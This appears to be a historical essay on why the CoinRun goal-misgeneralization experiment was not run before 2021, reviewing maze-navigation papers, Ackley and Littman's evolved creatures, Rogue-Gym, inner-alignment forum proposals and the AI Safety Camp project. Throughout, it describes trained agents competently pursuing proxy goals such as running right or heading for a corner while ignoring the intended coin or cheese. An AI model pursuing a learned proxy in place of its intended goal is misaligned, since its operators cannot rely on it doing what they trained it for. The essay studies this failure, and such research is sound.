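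A researcher who wanted a platform game before December 2018 would have had to write one. This was possible, since generating levels by algorithm was an old technique, but much of CoinRun's value came from its tuning. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that existing algorithms could learn nearly all of its levels, and they mixed easy levels with hard ones so that the agent would improve gradually. Someone working alone in 2017 would have had to get this balance right and find out how many levels the agent needed.

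Mazes were simpler to make. The 2018 paper also includes a maze game, RandomMazes, which generates its mazes with an algorithm that Joseph Kruskal published in 1956, the same one the 2021 team used. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it, so it needs recurrent memory to explore efficiently. Memorization was a greater problem than in CoinRun. After training on 16,000 levels, the agents solved 87.5 percent of new mazes, compared with 97.8 percent of new CoinRun levels, and they needed about 128,000 training mazes to reach 99 percent. A generator can easily produce that many mazes, and the training length was the same 256 million timesteps.

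Moving the goal in RandomMazes would have been at least as easy as moving the coin in CoinRun. A researcher could have put the goal in one corner during training and anywhere in the maze afterwards. The agent's partial view of the maze would have complicated the result, because an agent that cannot see the goal has to search for it and might sensibly pass through the corner while searching. A maze small enough to show in full, like the five-by-five mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, avoids this problem and takes less compute to train on.

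Others had used generated mazes before OpenAI did. Cobbe and colleagues cite an April 2018 study that trained and tested agents on separate sets of gridworld mazes. That study was about memorization, so it is evidence that the environment existed by then, but not that anyone had an agent skilled enough for this experiment. The RandomMazes results are the first strong evidence of skill on new mazes. The experiment was probably possible before those results, because small mazes are much easier than platform games, but this is a judgement.

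The gridworlds in DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* had the fewest requirements. The agent sees the whole of a small grid, with apples, shields, monsters or trees in random positions, and has no maze to solve. By 2015 deep reinforcement learning agents could learn Atari games from the screen, which is a harder task. A researcher at that time could have programmed either the monster world or the tree world in a few days. The DeepMind researchers trained their agents with a newer algorithm, but the result does not seem to depend on it. The paper also includes an example of goal misgeneralization without deep learning.

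Other examples in the same paper did depend on later systems. In one, the researchers asked Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. All the worked examples in its instructions had two unknowns. When a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. Language models in 2018 were far too small and unskilled for this test. Another example used an agent from a separate DeepMind project. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and losing reward, although it could observe the reward. That experiment needed a sophisticated agent in a three-dimensional world with obstacles.

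All four of the 2021 team's tasks were modified Procgen games, so none could have been run in that exact form before December 2019, 18 months before the team published its results. The original CoinRun was released 30 months before publication, so a version of the coin experiment was possible a few weeks before 2019. A maze experiment was possible at least some months before 2019, and an experiment in the simplest gridworlds probably several years before, if a demonstration in so simple a world would have counted.

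## Earlier reinforcement learning results that came close

Well before CoinRun, researchers were training agents to reach goals that never moved, and one of them might have then moved a goal and reported what happened. If the agent kept its skills but pursued another identifiable target, that result would refute the third premise, that nobody had shown goal misgeneralization before 2021. It also matters whether the researchers distinguished this from ordinary failure, because a result they mistook for incompetence would not have alerted anyone else. The works below all fall short on at least one of these points, though one needed only a different setting in its final test.

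### Mazes with a goal that never moved

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to navigate three-dimensional mazes. The agent saw the maze in first person, as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and pieces of fruit along the way earned 1 or 2. Each time the agent reached the goal, the game moved it to a new starting point in the same maze, and it had to find the goal again as many times as it could before time ran out.

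In the "static" mazes, the goal and the fruit stayed in the same places in every episode and only the starting point changed. In other mazes, the goal moved to a new place at the start of each episode and stayed there until the end, so the agent had to find it once and then remember where it was.

In a static maze, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to go to the goal or to go to a particular spot. Langosco and colleagues later built the same ambiguity into their mazes by always putting the cheese in the top right corner. In 2016, Mirowski and colleagues compared how long the best agent of each design took to reach the goal for the first time in an episode with how long it took on later visits. The timings suggest that the static-maze agents had learned the spot. The I-maze in the table has four arms, and its goal moved between arms from one episode to the next.

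| Maze | Goal | Agent | First visit | Later visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small static maze | Always in the same place | No memory | 8.8 s | 8.7 s |
| Small static maze | Always in the same place | Memory and extra training signals | 5.9 s | 5.4 s |
| I-maze | Moves between episodes | No memory | 9.3 s | 9.0 s |
| I-maze | Moves between episodes | Memory and extra training signals | 9.9 s | 2.5 s |

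The agent with memory reached the I-maze goal four times as fast on later visits as on the first, because by then it had found out where the goal was. In the static maze it was barely faster after the first visit, so it probably knew where to go from the start. Equal times are weaker evidence of this for the agent without memory, which could not have remembered the goal in either maze.

The memoryless agents still earned 83 percent of a professional game player's score in the small static maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that some good strategies might need no memory, such as reacting directly to each view or following the walls, and gave this as a reason for using mazes with moving goals. That was sensible for a study of memory, but they scored each agent on the maze it had trained in, so their results don't show what a static-maze agent would do if its goal moved.

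In February 2018, ten months before CoinRun came out, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues varied the same factors more systematically in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*. They wanted to know whether such agents build something like a map and use it. They generated 1,100 mazes and tested a simplified version of DeepMind's agent in five set-ups. In the easiest, the starting point, goal and maze never changed. The next three varied the starting point, the goal or both within a single maze, and the hardest also varied the maze.

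They used two measures besides reward. One, which they took from the DeepMind study, compares the first search for the goal with the later returns to it. If the agent reaches the goal *N* times, first at timestep τ₁ and last at timestep τ_N, the ratio is

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N-\tau_1}.$$

An agent that reaches the goal at timesteps 300, 400, 500 and 600 has a ratio of 3, because its first search took three times as long as each return. The other measure is the distance the agent travelled on its returns divided by the length of the shortest route, so a value of 1 is perfect.

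With a fixed goal in a familiar maze, the distance measure was close to 1 even when the agents started each time from a random place, which means they took nearly the shortest route. The time ratio should also be about 1 in these cases because, as Dhiman and colleagues explained, the agents learn the goal's location during training. When the goal moved between episodes in a familiar maze, the time ratio rose above 1, so the agents were using what they had found, but they took longer routes than necessary.

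### The test that was missing

These fixed-goal agents met every requirement that the 2021 maze experiment placed on an agent, except that they were not tested in a new maze. They were skilled, the reward stayed in one place throughout their training, and the researchers knew that they had learned the place. The remaining step was to move the goal and observe the agents' behavior.

Dhiman and colleagues did not test agents trained with a fixed goal on a moved one. They defined a static goal as one that stays fixed through all training and testing episodes, and a random goal as one that moves for every new episode, so each agent met the same kind of goal placement in testing as in training.

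The omitted test would have needed little compute. The researchers averaged their results over 100 episodes of 1,200 timesteps in each of ten mazes, a total of 1.2 million timesteps. A single training run in the 2021 CoinRun experiment took 200 million. The agents already existed, and the game could already place goals at random.

They did change the mazes between training and testing in other ways. They trained agents with randomly textured walls and with apples, worth 1 point each, scattered along the corridors, then tested them without the textures and without the apples. Neither change made a significant difference. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network, much as Langosco and colleagues did in a 2022 paper. For most of an episode, the agent responded mainly to a thin band across the middle of the image. This doesn't show whether it was looking for the goal or for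 the surroundings it associated with the goal.

An agent trained with a fixed goal would very probably have gone to the old spot, but that alone would have been weak evidence that it had learned a wrong goal. In a first-person maze the agent can't see the goal from a distance, and if the goal could be anywhere, the place where it has always been is a reasonable place to try first. Better evidence would have been an agent that walked past the goal in plain view, or kept circling the empty spot after finding nothing there. Even then, the agent might only have been repeating the turn it had learned for each corridor. Varying the starting point makes that less plausible, but only a new maze, like those in the 2021 test, could have ruled it out.

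Dhiman and colleagues also tested agents in new mazes, but these agents lacked the skill. They were trained on up to 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 others. Reward rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off, and on the two measures, the agents showed no sign of using anything they had learned about the layout. The researchers then put them in simple mazes with only two routes to the goal. The agent took the shorter route 50.4 percent of the time in a square loop and 42.6 percent of the time in another simple maze, both consistent with chance. In the loop, it set off in whatever direction it was facing.

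Both routes in the loop led to the goal, so "keep going the way you are facing" was not a rival target, though it slightly resembles "run right". The agent had not learned to choose between the routes, and Dhiman and colleagues correctly described this as a failure to generalize. In their study, the skilled agents were tested only in the mazes they had trained in, and the agents tested in new mazes had little skill.

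### Creatures that inherited their preferences

A much older experiment is closer to the theory of goal misgeneralization than to the CoinRun experiment. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that lived on a grid, ate plants, avoided carnivores and reproduced when they had stored enough energy. The programmers did not write a reward function, and evolution determined what each creature found rewarding.

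Every creature had two small neural networks. An evaluation network turned whatever the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. The creature inherited this network's weights and kept them unchanged for life. An action network chose its moves, starting from inherited weights and then learning from experience. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world from the published description. They write the learning signal as

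$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where *E* is the evaluation and *x* is what the creature senses at each timestep. Suppose that a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6. The signal is positive, and the creature becomes more likely to make that move again. A creature whose evaluation fell near plants would teach itself to keep away from them, and would probably starve before it had offspring.

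Ackley and Littman's creatures fit the strict definition of inner alignment better than the CoinRun agent does in one respect. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but each creature learns to satisfy its own evaluation, which an observer can read directly from the weights. However, Ackley and Littman wrote the learning process, and evolution supplied only the objective, whereas training produces both in a mesa-optimizer.

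During Ackley and Littman's experiment, the inherited preferences became somewhat less tied to survival. They tracked the genes that affected how creatures behaved around food. Early in the run, the genes for evaluating food were much the same throughout the population, while the genes for the initial action weights varied. Later, the evaluation genes varied and the action genes were much the same.

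Ackley and Littman explained this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning first makes a behaviour possible and evolution then makes it innate. Newborns in the early population did not know to approach food. They could learn to do so only if their evaluation network favoured food, so creatures without that preference tended to die. Over many generations, creatures appeared that approached food from birth. The preference then mattered less for survival, so natural selection stopped weeding out creatures that lacked it, and mutations accumulated in the genes that encoded it.

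Ackley and Littman therefore separated the creatures' preferences from their behaviour, which the 2021 team managed only with difficulty when it compared the CoinRun critic with the actor. The creatures also remained competent, since they went on eating. But the greater variety in their evaluation genes shows only that they differed in how much they valued food, not that any of them skilfully pursued something else. Their preferences could also drift only so far, because the creatures kept learning from their evaluations for as long as they lived, whereas a CoinRun critic has no influence on the actor after training. A creature that was born approaching food but disliked being near it would gradually have unlearned the habit, and natural selection would then have worked against it again.

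Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out. This is weak evidence that the population died out because its preferences no longer served it, since it was a single case and populations in such a world usually died out. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, 3,521 of the 4,000 populations that had both learning and evolution died out within 2,000 timesteps.

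In the original 1992 experiments, populations with both learning and evolution survived longest, those with only learning came close behind, and those with only evolution did much worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo found the same order in their rebuilt version, with average survival times of 1,075, 1,015 and 837 timesteps. Populations that moved at random lasted 864 timesteps, slightly longer than those with only evolution. The small difference between learning with and without evolution suggests that inherited preferences had little time to affect survival.

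Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped every trial at 2,000 timesteps because of hardware limits, so they did not repeat the long run. Repeating it exactly would be difficult anyway. According to them, the 1992 paper gives few of its settings, omits the learning rates and code, and reports no statistical tests. Testing whether drifting preferences can kill a population would require running many populations for a long time and comparing them with others whose evaluation networks could not mutate.

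### The coin was always on the right

The CoinRun result that came closest to demonstrating goal misgeneralization appeared in *Rogue-Gym*. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) proposed a new game, modelled on the dungeon game Rogue, for testing how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. To explain why the field needed one, they pointed out that in CoinRun the player always starts on the left and the coin is always on the right, so an agent can do well on almost every level by moving or jumping to the right. They tested a program that chose at random between "right" and "right-jump", and it completed about 62 percent of the levels.

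Two years before the 2021 result, two researchers at the University of Tokyo had identified the proxy and measured how far an agent with no skill could get by following it. They could also have run the rest of the experiment, since they trained agents with PPO in their own game, some with a network almost the same as the one in the CoinRun paper.

The Rogue-Gym paper argued that CoinRun's levels share an "undesirable structural similarity" that allows a kind of cheating, and used a right-running program as evidence that the game was too easy to exploit. It compared this with a known problem in Atari games, where an algorithm can score well by memorizing one good sequence of actions if the game unfolds identically every time. The paper's remedy was Rogue-Gym, a game whose levels vary more. Its experiments with trained agents used Rogue-Gym rather than CoinRun, so whether trained CoinRun agents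 had learned to run right remained open.

The 62 percent figure could not have settled that question, because it measures only how many levels a program can finish by blindly going right. A trained agent's much higher score could not have settled it either, because the coin was also on the right in the test levels.

Rogue-Gym would not have separated a proxy from the intended goal either. Its agents collect gold and earn a bonus of 50 for each new floor, and in the experiments the training and test dungeons came from the same generator with different random seeds. The variety rules out a fixed sequence of moves, but any regularity that the generator builds into every dungeon appears in both training and testing. If the generator tended to place the stairs far from the starting room, an agent that just walked away from where it started would do well in both. Making levels more varied removes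 the proxies that the designer has noticed, but an agent that follows one of the others can still score well.

None of these works demonstrates goal misgeneralization, so they are consistent with the third premise. But that premise is a claim about what is absent from a large literature, and a single overlooked experiment could disprove it. The works do contradict a stronger version of the premise, that nobody had noticed the ingredients of goal misgeneralization. Mirowski and colleagues, Dhiman and colleagues, and Kanagawa and Kaneko had each described a way of earning the reward that did not require the ability they were trying to test.

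### Why such failures looked like overfitting

Part of the explanation is that researchers often tested agents in ways that could not have revealed a wrong goal. Dhiman and colleagues complained that it was common to train and test navigation agents on the same maps, changing only the starting point and the goal. They also described a 2016 study whose "unseen" test maps had new wall textures but the same layout as the training maps.

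By 2018 more researchers were testing agents outside their training conditions, mostly to see how far the score would fall. Kanagawa and Kaneko summarize several of these studies. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on generated gridworld mazes and found that typical remedies for overfitting often failed, although more training levels helped. Farebrother and colleagues tested Atari agents on alternative modes of the same games and reduced overfitting with a penalty on large network weights. Higgins and colleagues changed the colours or locations of objects in three-dimensional navigation tasks, which is almost exactly the kind of change that exposes a wrong goal. Kanagawa and Kaneko report the result of that work as a better generalization score.

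Such a score is usually the average reward on the test levels, as in Rogue-Gym, and an average cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose two agents each play 100 CoinRun levels with moved coins, and each gets the coin on 40 of them. Both have an average reward of 4 out of 10. On the remaining 60 levels, the first agent falls into a pit or hits an enemy, while the second gets through unharmed but passes the coin and stops at the far wall. Anyone who sees only the average rewards will conclude that both agents generalize badly.

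To distinguish an agent that plays badly from one that plays well but pursues the wrong goal, a researcher has to record where each episode ended as well as how much reward it brought, as Langosco and colleagues did. This takes almost no extra work, but researchers have little reason to do it unless they already suspect that an agent that plays well can get a low score.

Calling a failure overfitting also affects what people try next. The natural remedies for overfitting are more training levels or a restriction on the network, and these work when the agent has memorized details of its levels. More levels do not help when the agent has learned a proxy that holds on all of them, so a proxy can look like a persistent case of overfitting. A plateau in the score is not a reliable sign of a proxy, because the maze agents of Dhiman and colleagues also stopped improving after 100 training mazes,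 and their problem was that they had never learned to plan a route.

Researchers reasonably blamed overfitting, because it caused most of the failures. When nearly every agent loses its skills in a new environment, researchers have little reason to check whether one still has them but is pursuing a different goal.

Researchers at the time also did not necessarily consider it a mistake for an agent to learn a location. Dhiman and colleagues call a fixed goal in a fixed maze, with a random starting point, a "textbook version" of the reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent succeeds by learning the best way to one place from everywhere else. If someone then moves the goal, the obvious description is that the agent faces a new task and needs more training. The agent has failed at the old task only if the designers meant it to seek the goal wherever it was, and in 2018 they had no particular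 reason to say whether they did.

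## Why alignment researchers had not run the experiment

Before 2019, most people who trained game-playing agents had no particular reason to ask whether an agent was pursuing the goal or just going to where the goal usually was. Alignment researchers had a reason, because they had been writing for years about systems that end up pursuing something other than what they were optimized for. In September 2019, several of them described experiments very similar to the moved-coin experiment and invited others to run them. CoinRun was public by then and a training run cost about $100, but the moved-coin result did not appear until May 2021.

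The fourth premise of the argument about the delay is that researchers had everything they needed except attention to the question. This premise needs separate tests for the period before those proposals and for the 20 months after them.

### From daemons to a moved coin

The idea is older than the tools for testing it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised something similar in an online discussion on 31 December 2003, and the article that popularized the name, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, dates from "probably in 2016". A "daemon" is an optimizer that emerges from heavy optimization of something else. Arbital's example is evolution. Natural selection optimized DNA to build organisms that reproduce, and in one case it produced brains that did their own optimizing. The goals of those brains at first matched reproductive fitness, but in modern humans they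 no longer reliably do. Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then at the forefront of theoretical work on AI safety.

A month before CoinRun came out, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) introduced the "reward-result gap" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The gap is the difference between the reward an agent trains on and the reward an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues named the inner alignment problem and imagined an agent that learns to reach red doors. On 30 August *2-D Robustness* distinguished failures of capability from failures of objective.

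Researchers called for experiments within weeks. Evan Hubinger listed five in a forum post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), and on 23 September published a fuller plan for one of them, a maze-solving agent. A few days later Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests as a small environment for the same purpose. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had written a similar plan. On 7 October Shah's research digest, the Alignment Newsletter, ran an issue on creating environments for studying inner alignment failures.

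More than a year then passed without a published result. In February 2021 Hubinger was still using an imaginary maze to explain the problem on the podcast AXRP. By then a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, was working on real agents. The team published a paper in May 2021 and a forum post on 23 June. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the work that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the full paper appeared there in 2022.

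Counting from the release of CoinRun, the wait divides as follows.

| Period | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to June 2019 | 6 months | The game was public, but few people had a clear idea of the failure to look for |
| June to September 2019 | 3 months | The idea was in print, with an imaginary maze as its illustration |
| September 2019 to early 2021 | About 16 months | Several experimental designs were public |
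| Early 2021 to May 2021 | About 4 months | The camp team did the work |

### The missing distinction

The best explanation is that researchers before June 2019 lacked a clear idea of what to test. Discussions of daemons supplied only part of that idea. The evolution example included the possibility that a system's goals could match its training for a while and then diverge. But a daemon was an optimizer that arose under very strong optimization, and the worry concerned artificial general intelligence, so nothing in these discussions would have prompted someone to test an agent by moving an object in a small video game. Hubinger and colleagues later wrote that the daemon framework was potentially misleading, partly because the word "daemon" has human-like connotations.

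The reward-result gap came closer to the idea of goal misgeneralization. An observer who watched the CoinRun agent run past the coin would infer a reward such as "reach the end" instead of "touch the coin", so the agent has a gap. But an agent that heads for the coin and keeps falling into pits may also have one, if the observer takes the falls as intended. The term alone did not distinguish an incompetent agent from a competent one with a different goal, and the coin experiment depends on that distinction. Langosco and colleagues credit the 2019 texts as "perhaps the first" to make the distinction explicit.

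Vladimir Mikulik remarked in *2-D Robustness* that the two kinds of failure corresponded to what Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures in a post on worst-case performance. A few people had therefore already drawn this distinction when discussing how to make very capable systems reliable, but they did not turn it into a test for existing agents.

The way researchers usually talked about reinforcement learning also hid the problem. Leike and colleagues proposed splitting alignment into learning what to achieve, in the form of a reward function, and learning how to achieve it, by training an agent on that reward. One advantage, they wrote, was that someone who understands the reward function knows "what the agent is optimizing for". The CoinRun agent is a counterexample, since its reward function is one line long and its designers understood it. Leike and colleagues did write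 that their approach made it possible to distinguish the policy's alignment from the reward model's, and they mentioned poor performance outside the training distribution as a known weakness of machine learning. But they set out to solve problems that a correct reward would remove.

A commenter on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* found the same confusion in the phrase "RL agent". It can mean a policy produced by reinforcement learning or an agent that aims to maximize reward, and the first need not be the second. Hubinger replied that the second usage "just seems confused". The commenter answered that a search for the term would turn up many statements that such an agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward, which was harmless for most research but misleading for safety. A researcher who assumes that a trained agent seeks reward would conclude that an agent that passes the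 coin had failed to find or recognize it.

How much of the delay the missing idea explains depends on the starting point. Someone could probably have built a suitable gridworld by about 2015, and researchers lacked the idea for most of the next four years. If we start from CoinRun, the missing idea explains six months of the delay, or nine at most.

### What the proposers thought they needed

The idea for the experiment was available from September 2019, at least to readers of the forums where alignment researchers posted. One of the five experiments on Hubinger's list was to train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, and then test it where those objectives called for different behavior. Hubinger suggested looking for a proxy that the agent "pursues competently off-distribution" while scoring badly on the true reward. This describes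 the CoinRun result. But Hubinger and the people who replied also attached conditions to the experiment, nearly all of which turned out to be unnecessary.

Several researchers doubted that the agents of the time could keep their skills in a new situation, which the demonstration required. Hubinger believed that a demonstration was possible, but called this "definitely a questionable assumption". Shah was less optimistic that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, though he thought they might in complex ones with enough data. He thought the maze experiment would need something like SATNet, a network component that solves logical constraints.

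The doubt was reasonable for the test that Hubinger described, in which an agent trained on small mazes with a green arrow marking the end would then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Barnett's design also changed two things at once, moving the agent to a maze much larger than any in training and reversing the balance of keys and chests. A larger maze tests whether skills carry over to harder problems, which is a separate and more demanding question.

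Shah thought that if only the arrow's position changed, an ordinary network with memory would more likely than not still be able to solve mazes, whichever target it went for. If the maze also grew, Shah thought the network would more likely than not fail completely. The 2021 CoinRun test changed only the coin's position and used the same generator for the rest of the level. Cobbe and colleagues had already shown that an agent could learn nearly all such levels if it trained on enough of them. The method was therefore available in a published paper and a forum comment, but no one combined them before 2021.

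Hubinger's maze could also have hidden goal misgeneralization. Its intended goal was a place, the end of the maze, and its proxy was a visible object, the arrow. The 2021 team used the opposite arrangement, with an object (the cheese) as the goal and a place (the corner) as the proxy, and its agent went to the corner. If someone had run the 2019 design as written, with the end always in the same corner, an agent with the same tendencies would have gone to the end of the maze and ignored the arrow, and the experimenter would have recorded a success.

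### Too obvious to be worth doing

Another objection was that the result would be trivial. Hubinger warned that if the experimenter deliberately makes two rewards identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. Shah agreed that building such an environment was neither interesting nor surprising. Hubinger thought that even the trivial version would convey much of the problem, but wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure doesn't depend on contrived cases. The proxies also had to be obvious enough for an experimenter to test them one by one. Hubinger expected that finding an environment that met these demands would take up a significant part of any project.

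CoinRun met these conditions. OpenAI's researchers had built it to measure generalization, and they put the coin at the right-hand end of every level because that is how platform games work, so nobody had added the proxy to trap an agent. The coin's fixed position was also easy to spot, and Kanagawa and Kaneko had noted it in their 2019 paper on Rogue-Gym. Hubinger's own suggestions were a physics sandbox, Minecraft and a gridworld. The three maze tasks of 2021 are easier to dismiss as trivial, because the team deliberately made the proxy coincide with the goal.

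Shah had low expectations for a more basic reason, arguing that an agent could learn so many goals that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that finding out which one didn't seem very helpful. Someone who already believes this learns little from seeing it confirmed. jbkjr and Langosco acknowledged in 2021 that the problem might already seem obvious to many alignment researchers, and wrote that they hoped to convince others.

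But some of what the experiments showed was not obvious. Nobody in the 2019 discussions predicted that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels would largely prevent the CoinRun agent from misgeneralizing, or that the actor and the critic would learn different proxies. Shah did say that such work was likely to bring unexpected insights. Researchers who thought the experiment was dull were judging its main result, and it is hard to value in advance what else people will learn by running an experiment.

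### Realism and search

Shah also wanted to persuade machine learning researchers, and so preferred a much more realistic setting, "like Minecraft". This was sensible, because toy demonstrations are easy to dismiss, but it made the project far bigger. Building an agent that plays Minecraft competently was a research goal in its own right in 2019, whereas the CoinRun agent needed 200 million timesteps on one graphics processor. ICML accepted the CoinRun work in 2022 even though the setting was a cartoon game.

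The most contested condition was internal search. Hubinger held that an agent must search over possible actions or plans to have an objective that could fail to carry over. Hubinger thought ordinary networks might learn to do this, but *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* suggests that the experimenter might have to build an optimizer into the network as a layer. The reply for the Alignment Newsletter favoured running experiments straight away, but its writer doubted that the techniques of the time could demonstrate powerful learned search.

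Others rejected the condition at once. Shah objected that a network could learn rules of thumb that don't look like search but still carry over well to new situations, and that an observer could infer a goal from its behaviour. Under Barnett's post, one commenter doubted that a key-collecting agent with a very simple policy would count as a mesa-optimizer. Another asked why that mattered, since the danger comes from an agent whose skills generalize while its objective does not. The first commenter accepted that the demonstration would be exciting even if the agent did no search, and said it would at least provide "a concrete agent to disagree about".

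That exchange took place in 2019, so the demand for search can't have blocked everyone, though it probably made the experiment look harder to the person promoting it most actively. Hubinger explained the strict definition in the 2021 podcast. Two models can behave identically in training, one because it has an internal objective and the other because it has a collection of heuristics, and they may then behave differently elsewhere. Predicting which of them training will produce requires knowing which is simpler for the network to represent, so the definition has to refer to internal structure. This is a good argument for studying the inside of networks, but a weaker one for applying the strict definition to demonstrations, because a new test level can distinguish goals that the training levels could not, as Hubinger's own maze was meant to do.

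The networks that Langosco and colleagues used had no memory or built-in solver and were not known to perform search. Their results therefore don't demonstrate a learned optimizer, and the scepticism of 2019 still stands on that point. Researchers were mistaken only in treating a learned optimizer as a prerequisite for the experiment.

One reply to Barnett proposed simplifying the experiment by dropping the maze and starting with keys and boxes on an open grid. Another proposed showing the agent only the five-by-five area around it and giving it a memory, on the theory that an agent with a full view would more easily discover the right policy. The 2021 agent had no memory and still collected surplus keys.

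### Nobody to do the work

Hubinger and Shah had each designed an experiment and left it for others to run. In the thread under Hubinger's plan, Shah linked to the Berkeley proposal, said there were no plans to work on it soon, and asked anyone who took it up to get in touch to avoid duplicating effort. Hubinger called the earlier list "mostly just a brain dump" and warned that all the proposals still needed a lot of work, but told readers they needed no permission to start and offered help by email.

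A shortage of available researchers fits the 16 quiet months better than any of the doubts does. A researcher who doubted the assumption could have tested it with a few days of computing, but somebody had to adapt the game, get the training code to work and look at the results, and the people who had thought hardest about the question were doing other things. The shortage is also consistent with the low expectations, since people with little time choose the projects they think will teach them most. However, somebody may have tried the experiment, seen only clumsy agents and published nothing, and the public record would look the same.

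Some safety researchers were already training agents on CoinRun, but to study other questions. In July 2019, OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, reported in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) that agents could fail dangerously on new levels even after performing perfectly in training. The group tested agents in gridworlds and in CoinRun. A standard algorithm still ran into catastrophes in new gridworlds after training on 1,000 of them. Several changes, including averaging several networks, reduced these failures in the gridworlds, but simple averaging made no significant difference in CoinRun. The group was counting accidents, and its new CoinRun levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so the coin was always at the right-hand end. The work appeared only three weeks after the paper by Hubinger and colleagues,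 so the group could hardly have taken that paper's ideas into account.

The next group had more time to do so. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick (2020), in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, describe a project from AI Safety Camp 2020. They trained PPO agents on four Procgen games, including CoinRun, and saved copies of the agents at different stages of training. They recorded these agents playing 2,000 episodes per game on 2,000 different levels, then used the recordings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two stretches of play is better. The method, T-REX, needs only a ranking of the recordings and does not use the game's actual reward.

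Their reward models did badly, and one reason they found was reliance on something like a proxy. The predicted reward followed a "U" shape over an episode, starting negative and then rising. The team concluded that a simple rule of giving more reward to later timesteps could explain most of the performance. This rule would make sense in CoinRun, because an agent that lasts longer has usually got nearer to the coin. They suspected that the model was somehow inferring the timestep from the background images. They also noticed that in Fruitbot, a game that penalizes picking up the wrong items, the model learned to reward fruit but not to penalize the other items.

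In mid-2020, three people interested in AI safety had trained CoinRun agents, were looking for failures of generalization, and had found that a learned reward could follow the wrong cue. They tested the reward model for this but not the agents, which they could have tested just by moving the coin. Their write-up has unfinished summaries and notes about plots still to make, which illustrates how much a small team can get done in a few months. They could not get a colleague's evaluation method to work with their code, and one heading is "Nothing in Deep RL is that easy". They might have run into similar problems with Hubinger's maze.

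### How the 2021 project came about

The camp's 2021 edition ran online for four months, with six teams. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the objective robustness team had three members, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Its stated goal was an explicit demonstration, as requested in the 2019 posts. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed the idea.

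Lee Sharkey was on another team, working with three others to interpret a CoinRun agent. They were training a model of the game to generate the sequences of play that most activate particular neurons. Sharkey proposed using Procgen for the objective robustness project and thought of the CoinRun demonstration. Langosco and Pfau then changed the games. Max Chiswick, who had been on the reward-learning team the year before and was now on Sharkey's, helped adapt the training code.

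The question had been in circulation since 2019, and at least four people had come up with some version of the experiment. The camp added what had been in short supply, a few months of several people's time and somebody who knew CoinRun well enough to see that it already contained the ambiguity everyone was trying to design. Shah and Hubinger, who had not run their own experiments, gave the team guidance and feedback throughout. The AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for the work.

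The fourth premise is therefore wrong as stated for the second period. The people best able to pose the question did give it attention. But they had no version of the experiment that was easy enough to run and no one free to run it, and they overestimated the difficulty partly because they were aiming for something more ambitious.

### The charge of neglect

A harsher explanation is that the field worked on theory when it should have been running experiments. Nora Belrose made a general form of this charge in a 2023 debate about pausing AI development. She said that before GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), the alignment community had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so it did theoretical research, argued philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning. She thought this work had contributed very little to understanding how to align powerful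 AI, and might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the analogy with evolution, the distinction between inner and outer alignment, and the picture of AIs as rigid maximizers of a utility function.

Belrose was arguing that alignment research needs capable models to work on. She was not complaining that anybody had missed the coin experiment, and she discounts toy experiments of that kind. A lack of advanced models also doesn't explain the delay, because a small network from 2018 was enough to produce the result. Her view could explain the delay only if theory took up effort that would otherwise have gone into experiments like this one.

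The history of safety experiments is evidence against that addition. Between 2016 and 2018 researchers published a good deal of empirical work on safety, much of which Leike and colleagues cite. OpenAI published its boat-racing example. Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human judgements of short video clips in 2017, and others extended the method with recorded demonstrations in Atari games the following year. DeepMind researchers released a set of gridworlds for safety problems, and several groups studied how to keep agents from causing side effects, including a team at the first AI Safety Camp in 2018 that worked in gridworlds. These researchers knew how to train small agents and weren't waiting for a theory before doing so. They mostly asked whether the reward captured what people wanted, which directed their attention to the reward function, and the reward function in CoinRun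 had nothing wrong with it.

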